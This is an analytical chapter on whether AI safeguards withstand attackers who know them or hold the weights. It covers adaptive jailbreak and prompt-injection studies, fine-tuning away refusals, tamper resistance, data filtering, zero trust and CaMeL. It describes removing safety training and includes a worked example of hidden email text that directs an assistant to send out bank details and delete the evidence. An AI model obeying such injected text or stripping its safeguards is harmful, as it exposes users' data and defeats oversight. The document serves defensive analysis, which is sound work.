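Attackers who know how a safeguard works are dangerous enough. Those who have the weights can also change it. The difference can be written precisely. Let f(θ, x) be the answer that a model with weights θ gives to request x. To withstand an attacker who knows the whole system but can only send requests, a safeguard must ensure that

f(θ, x) is harmless for every x.

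To withstand someone who has downloaded the model, it must ensure that

f(θ′, x) is harmless for every x and every θ′ the attacker can afford to make from θ.

The possible altered weights θ′ include the original weights, so the requirement for a released model is always at least as strict as for one whose weights are withheld. A safeguard that cleverly worded requests can bypass fails both requirements, and one that resists them may still fail when someone edits the weights. No safeguard can meet the stricter requirement against an attacker with an unlimited budget, who could train a dangerous model from scratch. A developer could reasonably aim to make removing the safeguard cost about as much as training that model.

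Current safeguards do badly even on the easier test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers on most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence had let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test but let through 96% of theirs. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants. Where they compared the two approaches, the best automated method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

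Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for their assumption that the attacker knows the design. They also assume a large computing budget, and say that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can defeat it in a day. No defence they tested came close to the security margin of a good cryptographic key, whether or not the model's weights were public.

MELON, one of the twelve defences, depends partly on attackers not knowing a hidden instruction, so it shows roughly how much secrecy can add. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when attackers knew nothing about the defence and 95% when they had full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This makes it useful as an extra layer, but a company that relied on it as its main protection would be making the mistake Kerckhoffs warned about.

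Researchers tested more defences against adaptive attackers in 2026, and some held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that revised its approach after each round. Every defence that relied on the model itself for protection eventually broke, but a filter in the surrounding application, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Similarly, the text-based defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) weakened somewhat under adaptive attack, but no attacker, even one with full inside knowledge, could make the system authorize a forbidden action. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests combinations of defences against attackers who know which defences they face, which is a harder test than any of those defences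 originally faced.

These results support Kerckhoffs's principle, since a few defences held even though the attackers understood them. The filter worked because the attackers could study it but couldn't remove it, so in a hosted system, control over the running software can partly serve the purpose of a cipher's key. The results are of little use for a released model, because people who download it can leave the filter out.

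### Victims who never chose the system

AI safeguards are a security system, but they differ from a cipher in whom they protect. An army chooses a cipher to protect its own messages and can replace it if it fails. A model's safeguards often protect people who have nothing to do with the model. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal using an open-weight model didn't choose the model, can't patch it and may never learn which one the criminal used.

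Shevlane and Dafoe traced how AI researchers came to overlook this. In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them complained that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. That delay gives a software vendor time to write a patch, but nobody was developing a similar fix to stop people from believing fake news.

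Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often exploits features of social life that are useful and hard to give up. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognize one another by voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but companies would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also train their models to evade a published detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does.

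*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agreed that releasing AI models probably favours attackers more than releasing software does, though it also called this conclusion tentative. Neither work rests on measurements of actual attacks. The disaster feared in the early alarm about GPT-2 did not happen. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* recalls that people also described open weights as extremely dangerous when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and that this worry passed too. This record should make people cautious about the next warning, but it is little evidence of what would happen with much more capable models.

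According to the Cybersecurity Wiki summary of Swire's model, the case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to others. Releasing a model's weights can violate all three assumptions. It gives attackers a tool as well as information. Outsiders may design better safeguards after studying the weights, but attackers won't install those safeguards. A hospital's defences improve only if someone uses the model, or what they learned from it, to fix the hospital's systems. That may happen with software, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. It is less clear how a potential victim of a biological attack could use the model for protection.

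### What outside scrutiny can fix

The best formal support for openness comes from Park and Park's *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026). They observe that security experts have long defended openness from experience, with hardly any theory or data, and that AI companies have begun to justify secrecy about their models as software vendors once did. They use a mathematical model to examine who will search a system for flaws if searching a closed system costs more than searching an open one.

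Suppose three honest researchers and one criminal each choose one of two systems to search for flaws. Whoever finds a flaw first wins, and players who search the same system have equal chances. Finding a flaw is worth $2,000 to a researcher, who reports it, and $20,000 to the criminal, who exploits it. The open system costs nothing to examine and the closed one costs $1,500.

If the researchers all search the open system, each can expect to make about $667. A researcher who moved to the closed system to compete with the criminal could expect to earn $1,000 but spend $1,500, a loss of $500. The criminal can expect $18,500 from searching the closed system alone, but only $5,000 from joining the researchers. So nobody wants to move, and secrecy keeps the researchers out of the closed system but leaves the criminal searching it for flaws.

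Park and Park prove a version of this result under much more general conditions, with many hackers and systems, different levels of skill and some variation in what people gain. The proof requires enough hackers, although they argue that realistic numbers suffice, and requires that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems for free. Anderson's symmetry result treated openness as changing how quickly people find flaws, but Park and Park show that it can also change who finds them.

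This is a strong argument for inviting outsiders to test AI safeguards, but a weaker one for releasing weights, because an honest researcher's discovery helps only if someone can fix the flaw. The developer of a closed model can block a reported jailbreak for every user. When a researcher shows that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, every existing copy keeps the flaw, even if the researcher found it before any attacker did.

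A developer can also meet Park and Park's definition of openness without publishing weights. Their definition includes documenting a system, paying people who report flaws and promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith. An AI company could do all of this for a hosted model and also give selected researchers deeper access. Security engineers have good reason to distrust companies that ask the public to trust safeguards that outsiders may not test. Outside scrutiny is the remedy, but only some kinds require the weights to be publicly downloadable.

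### If attackers will get the weights anyway

Supporters of release can answer that weights won't stay private. Thieves might steal them, or rivals might train something just as good, so a prudent designer should assume that attackers have them. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett compares efforts to protect weights with failed attempts to control encryption, the copying of music and films, and the source code of the Unix operating system. AT&T let universities have the code under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. By about 1995, the open-source system Linux offered a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix eventually disappeared.

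All of these cases involve things that many outsiders already had. Universities had the Unix code and customers had the films. A company that keeps its weights on a few guarded servers has a better chance of keeping them secret, although stealing them would be well worth a government's effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though this doesn't rule out undetected thefts. It also noted that some developers had made no public commitments to secure their weights. Muffett's history of Unix also mostly shows that open products can win in the market, not that they are safe.

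Even if theft is likely, it matters who ends up with the weights. A model may have thousands of potential misusers with very different abilities, whereas Shannon could treat "the enemy" as a single opponent. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against considering only the most capable misusers. They described a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use published work but could not have produced it themselves. A criminal gang that can run and fine-tune a large model but could never afford to train one gains a great deal from a release, while a government laboratory that can train its own gains little. If the laboratory steals the weights but doesn't share them, the gang still doesn't have them.

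Designers should therefore plan for stolen weights by strengthening the likely targets, as they would plan for a captured cipher machine. But assuming that one enemy has the weights is no reason to give them to all the others. Releasing a model does little harm if an equally capable one is already freely available. If the model is well ahead of anything the gang can download, the harm depends on how long that lead would have lasted and what defenders would have done with the time.

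Astral Codex Ten defends waiting before restricting open weights, even though it expects criminals to use them for hacking. It predicts that the first serious damage would provoke governments into a ban well before society was in danger of collapse. It applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, because AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The essay concedes that progress may be too fast, and attacks too rare, for a small warning to come first. A further problem with waiting is that a ban imposed after an attack can stop new releases but leaves the attacker's copy working. An army that learns of a leak, by contrast, can change its keys, and the old ones soon lose most of their value.

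### Encryption and Tor as precedents

Encryption is a harder case for those who would restrict models. Anyone can download it and nobody can recall it, and it can harm people who never chose to use it, as when ransomware gangs lock other people's files with strong ciphers. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Defenders of encryption replied that criminals would get it regardless and that restrictions would mostly harm honest users, and the government eventually loosened the restrictions. People defend Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, on similar grounds. Both dissidents and drug dealers use it, and if its operators could identify the dealers, a government could make them identify the dissidents.

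Open-weight models offer some of the same benefits. Tse and colleagues note that people can run them where sensitive data must stay on the premises, or where there is no reliable internet connection. A doctor can use one without sending patients' records to an AI company. Defenders may also need a tool that no vendor can refuse them, and Hugging Face needed one in July. Nvidia, quoted by Axios, said that defenders without such models are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most". A developer that is able to block attackers' requests could also block legitimate users such as hospitals, by mistake or under orders.

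Encryption became widespread partly because it was easy to reproduce. In the 1990s, activists mocked the rules restricting its export by printing a working encryption program on T-shirts. A government could hardly keep something that short from anyone who wanted it. The most capable models take enormous computing resources to train, so for a while a developer can keep them from people who couldn't build their own. The argument that restricting encryption was futile supports open weights only once many groups can make an equivalent model.

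Encryption also gives the person it protects an enormous advantage that can be calculated, even when the attacker has the same software. No comparable calculation exists when one person uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and another uses the same model to defend it. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed or hasn't yet had time to fix.

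## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

A released model could still meet Kerckhoffs's standard if its safeguards held no matter who retrained it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard inside a model survives attempts to remove it by changing the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (large language models), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), assumes an attacker who will spend much less than the model cost to train. A safeguard's usefulness depends on how much tampering it withstands and whether the people likely to misuse the model have the resources to do more.

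### Why refusal training fails

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and teaches the model to decline certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities. A little more training can bring those abilities back.

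OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a private copy to comply and to get better at biology. That copy scored above the human experts. Some of the gain came from the extra biology training, but most came from removing the refusals. OpenAI could bring the refusal rate close to zero without lowering the model's scores on difficult science questions.

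Most attackers don't have to do this work themselves. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 downloadable models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Honest users can also remove safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject and is a stronger method than refusal training. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could remove safeguards this way without noticing.

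### Training against simulated attacks

One response is to attack the model during training and teach it to resist. Tamirisa and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. They first gave a model an ordinary safeguard that suppressed its knowledge of a dangerous subject. They then repeated the following procedure 750 times:

1. Simulate attacks by fine-tuning copies of the model for 64 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.)
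2. Measure how much of the suppressed knowledge the attacked copies have recovered.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attacks would recover less, while penalizing any change in how it handles harmless text.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × (average success of the attacks on θ) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The numbers a and b set how much the developer cares about each goal. How the developer measures an attack's success also matters a lot. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to make them very large during the first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded as usual. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that an attacked copy would spread its predictions over many possible next words. This eventually worked against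 all 64 steps of the simulated attack.

TAR was tested on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows results on the biosecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. LLMU is the earlier method that held up best. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

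| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attacks | Biosecurity after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

LLMU suppressed knowledge almost as well as TAR until someone tampered with the model, and then most of the knowledge came back. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, or about 30% of its score above guessing. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the average loss was 10.6 points. TAR also did much less to protect refusals than to suppress knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model.

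Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some attacks unlike those in training still defeated TAR. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later outside evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They decided not to use TAR even as a baseline, partly because it was expensive and delicate.

The same thing has happened to other defences. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best methods last only several hundred steps when someone else tests them. This is partly because of how the inventors measure durability. Small changes to an attacker's settings can alter the result, and a defence that stops one kind of attack may fail against another. Tamirisa and colleagues used more attacks than most, but they chose many of them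 early on and added others after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. A real attacker would look for an attack that the developers hadn't tried.

### Leaving the knowledge out

When knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI tested this by filtering dual-use biology out of the training data.

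The filter began with a list of terms such as "pathogen", which another AI model had extracted from about 24,000 biology papers. Roughly 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which judged whether they were really about the dangerous subject. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

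The team then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard WMDP questions were a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance on it. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

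The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times what earlier defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

Filtering comes closer to Kerckhoffs's standard than any refusal does, because the attacker can know exactly how the filter works. The researchers published their code and models and withheld only the documents they had removed. The missing knowledge is a little like a key, because the attacker has everything else. But much of it is in published papers, so the protection depends on how hard it is to gather and use them.

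That difficulty is hard to judge. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that attack would cost about $100, and one ten times as long would cost about $1,000. It used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so tampering is still far less expensive than training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That might well deter an amateur, but perhaps not a government or a rich criminal group.

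A more serious weakness appears when the model can look things up. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which they could ask with or without giving the model the abstract. The filtered models did well with it. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, as intended, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

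O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it use a web browser. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained in a subject may be better at searching for information about it than an untrained one, as human experts are, but they knew of no test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering the training data would still make a model with internet access less useful to an attacker.

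Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because helping with a pathogen requires precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive or overly compliant without any special knowledge. They also trained filtered models on false information about biological threats, but this didn't improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the test.

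Light filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI applied an existing filter for hazardous material to gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A model can still learn a subject from the half that remains. Developers rarely say how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough the filtering was.

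### Putting the knowledge in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, but Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic developed a modular training method that produces several versions of a model in a single run.

One method adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. Ordinary text trains the general weights as usual, with a random module occasionally switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. When the text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module. The module learns from all of this text, but the general weights learn from only part of it, about half in the main experiment. Most of the specialized knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module after training removes that knowledge. Four modules give 16 possible versions of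 the model, because each can be kept or deleted.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as one trained normally on everything.

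Modules had a clear advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, a situation that a developer with an imperfect filter might face. Each model's score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same skill at predicting text on the forbidden subjects. Filtered models scored 0.85, because their training data still included unlabelled virology papers. The modular model scored 0.60, probably because a module that already specializes in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. The modular model still retained some knowledge of the forbidden subjects, although much of what it takes to predict a scientific paper is ordinary English. The researchers didn't test how useful the remaining knowledge would be to someone.

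The attack meant to restore the removed knowledge was also small, at about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The modular models resisted it about as well as filtered models did, but that doesn't show they would withstand the longer attack. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes bypassing the protection as relatively harder and more expensive for larger models. Part of the reason is that the attack stayed the same size while the models and their training data grew. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models fell further behind ordinary models of their own size but were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller models were.

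For an open release, the main advantage over filtering is that the developer also gets a complete model for trusted customers without a second training run. A developer that only wanted to publish one safe model could filter its data instead. It is unclear whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

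Casper and colleagues discuss a more drastic option, in which a developer publishes most of a model's layers but runs the rest on its own servers. Nobody could then use the model without the developer's help. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and sending data back and forth for every word makes the model slow. Users would also be unable to run the whole model themselves.

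### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can test how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training tools and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but couldn't train an equally good model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

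They made one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for cyberattack. They trained the biology version to comply with dangerous requests and solve biology problems, and improved its web browsing. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, to see whether gpt-oss was likely to be dangerous in itself. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology means the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers also compared the results with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to see whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

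In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model, but usually not by much. In cyberattack, the extra training hardly helped, and the model stayed below o3. No model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that an internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field.

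This was good evidence that releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 would add only a little to what attackers could already do. But the researchers had removed the refusals without much trouble, so it didn't show that the safeguards worked. The release was defensible because the underlying model wasn't capable enough to help attackers much, and that argument gets weaker as models improve. By July 2026, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models, so nobody could assume its worst case was still below o3.

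Comparing each new model only with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose a dangerous level of ability lies 20 points above today's best open model, and each new release improves on the last by 4 points. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend assessing absolute risk as well.

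They also list reasons why they may have underestimated a real attacker: their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try to restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. On the other hand, they didn't give the competing open models similar retraining, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But a test before release can't include the tools and training data that people will develop later, when an open-weight model will still be available.

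Even so, this is the right kind of test for an open-weight model, since testing the model only with its safeguards intact reveals little about the version an attacker will use. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open models, along with careful selection of training data. Such audits are also an example of the pre-release testing that Amodei called for in Anthropic's reply to the July letter.

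### What developers and researchers have not measured

Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model. Some of the others may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't check.

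The published tests are hard to compare. Some researchers measure attacks in steps, others in tokens, computing power or effort, and an attack of 500 steps may involve very different amounts of text depending on the batch size. Most researchers have studied only fine-tuning. People also compress models to run on cheaper hardware and merge them with other models, usually for harmless reasons, and these changes can weaken safeguards too. Casper and colleagues found no study that tested tamper-resistant methods against determined attackers who used the full range of modifications.

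The effect of filtering on larger models is also uncertain. A more capable model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that were weak even for their size and had no training as assistants, and they used multiple-choice questions instead of practical tasks. OpenAI tested a much stronger model against a much better-funded attacker, but the model had only refusal training and a fairly light filter. Neither study shows how well a capable, thoroughly filtered model would resist an attacker with a million dollars to spend.

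### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering is most likely to work when a dangerous ability depends on specialized facts that most users never need, as in parts of biology. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, only about 8% of the documents contained enough of the listed terms to be flagged, and models trained without them did just as well at everything outside biology. Some biologists would need the removed information for legitimate work, but programmers and lawyers probably wouldn't notice it was missing.

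Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. A programmer who can work out why a program crashes on an unusual input has already done much of the work of finding a security flaw, and writing code to exploit the flaw is also programming. Even if a developer deleted every security manual from the training data, a model that was good enough at reading and writing code might still be good at hacking. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

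OpenAI's experiment supports this worry. gpt-oss failed at capture-the-flag challenges mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, not because it lacked security knowledge. Training it on hacking therefore made little difference. But any developer building a better programming assistant will work on those same weaknesses, which is likely to improve the model's ability to hack as well. Refusals offered little protection here too, since the original gpt-oss never refused a request in OpenAI's cyber tests.

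TAR and modular training both appear to work for cybersecurity, but the tests measured something narrower than hacking. Tamirisa and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. A model could do badly on both tests and still find flaws in a program. Removing that ability would probably make the model worse at programming, and it would also take a tool away from defenders.

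## Perimeters, zero trust and the software around a model

Safeguards inside a model can fail, so a company that uses a model also needs protection in the software around it. Office networks once had a similar problem. Companies guarded the network's edge and trusted everything inside, so an attacker who got past the edge could go almost anywhere.

### From perimeters to zero trust

Perimeter defence blocks outsiders and treats whatever is inside the network as trusted. A company typically puts a firewall between its network and the internet, asks employees to log in, and lets them reach a wide range of files and systems. Suppose a payroll clerk types a password into a fake login page. The thief can log in as the clerk, copy the salary files and look for a way into the customer database. A dishonest employee can do the same without stealing a password. The firewall does little in either case,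 because the attacker is already inside.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) calls this movement between internal systems one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. It compares a trusted network to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then walk freely around the boarding area. Many organizations also no longer have a clear perimeter to guard, because employees work from home and much of the data sits on other companies' servers. The Jericho Forum publicized these problems in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust" for the alternative to relying on a perimeter.

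In their guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that may already be compromised. In practice, software in front of each resource checks who is making each request, from which device, and whether the organization's rules allow it. Permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. The thief with the clerk's password might still get the salary files, but would fail the separate check at the customer database.

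The thief fails because of least privilege, which means giving each user or component only the permissions its task needs. Payroll work doesn't require customer records. Engineers also "assume breach", designing each system as if an attacker were already on the network. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't let an attacker through. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, so using layers that work in different ways helps.

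Zero trust keeps access control and moves it to each resource, where it is usually stricter than it was at the network perimeter. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes the purpose as "secure authorized access". These restrictions make the network resilient, since a stolen password now exposes a few files instead of everything. Security engineering therefore gives no general reason to prefer resilience to access restriction.

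Zero trust also does not settle whether a developer should publish a model's weights, because its rules are meant to protect an organization's own resources. If a developer treats a dangerous ability as one of those resources, publishing the weights gives it to everyone permanently, which is the opposite of least privilege. A developer that hosts the model can follow least privilege more closely, for example by giving some abilities only to vetted users. But a developer that kept its weights private and let every employee copy them would be relying on a perimeter.

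### Treating the model as a component that can be deceived

An AI application usually connects a model to tools, programs it can call to search a mailbox or make a payment, for example. Zero trust here means treating the model as possibly faulty or under an attacker's influence. Language models are especially easy to influence because they receive the user's instructions and the text of an email as one stream of words, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any contained in the email.

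Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can fully fix prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* discusses training models to give instructions priority and marking which text is data, but points out that the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. It recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an attacker can trick it into misusing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing the risk and the possible damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

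Many developers of open-weight models leave much of this work to whoever deploys them. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. On average, single-prompt attacks succeeded 13% of the time and attacks over several turns succeeded 64% of the time. The multi-turn rate ranged from 26% for a small Google model to 93% for one from Mistral. These models are old now, but the researchers' explanation is still relevant. They observed that companies such as Meta and Mistral often release capable models with light safeguards and expect deployers to add their own.

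*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes making the whole system secure even though some of its parts are unreliable. It recommends separating instructions from data, applying least privilege, and controlling where information can flow. These controls belong at the point where the model's output becomes an action. A model can write a command to send the customer list to a stranger, but other software has to carry out the command, and that software can block it.

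### An email assistant with broad and narrow permissions

Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's messages and answer a supplier's question about a delivery. An attacker sent one of the messages and used white text on a white background to instruct the assistant to search the mailbox for bank details, send them to an outside address and then delete the message.

With broad permissions, the assistant can read, search, send and delete anything in the account. If the model follows the hidden line, the application carries out all three steps and the accountant sees an ordinary summary. Narrow permissions limit the assistant to opening that morning's messages and drafting replies, which the accountant must approve.

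| What the attacker wants | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Find bank details in old messages | The search works | The assistant can't open old messages |
| Send data to an outside address | The message goes out unseen | The accountant sees the draft and can stop it |
| Delete the evidence | The message disappears | The assistant has no tool for deleting |
| Put a false statement in the summary | Possible | Still possible |

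The model is equally easy to fool in both cases, but with narrow permissions it can do much less damage. The firm could still lose money if the summary falsely reports that the supplier has a new bank account, because the accountant might send the next payment to the attacker. The firm could add another layer by requiring someone to telephone a supplier before changing its bank details.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

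Fixed permissions are crude, because an assistant sometimes has a good reason to write to an address it has just read. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more flexible design called CaMeL, which decides whether to allow an action partly by tracking where the data came from.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

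1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that will fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
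4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its security rules. If the user already trusts that address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The privileged model never receives the instruction and the quarantined model can't forward anything, so the plan doesn't change. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Willison's earlier proposal used the same two models but didn't track data, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL catches the substitution in the last step.

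CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text can't add new actions to the plan, provided the interpreter works correctly. With good rules, it also keeps data from going to the wrong people. Neither protection requires a model to recognize an attack, so CaMeL can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. Willison contrasts it with AI filters that catch 99% of attacks, since attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

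The design can also benefit from open weights. The quarantined model has an easier job than the privileged one, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The user's messages then never have to reach an AI company.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary assistant, partly because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. If a user asks it to do whatever the latest email requests, it can't plan the steps because they depend on the email's contents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss by running CaMeL without security rules on a set of industrial tasks. Across five models, the completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower with CaMeL than without it. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models seem to plan around some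 of the difficulty.

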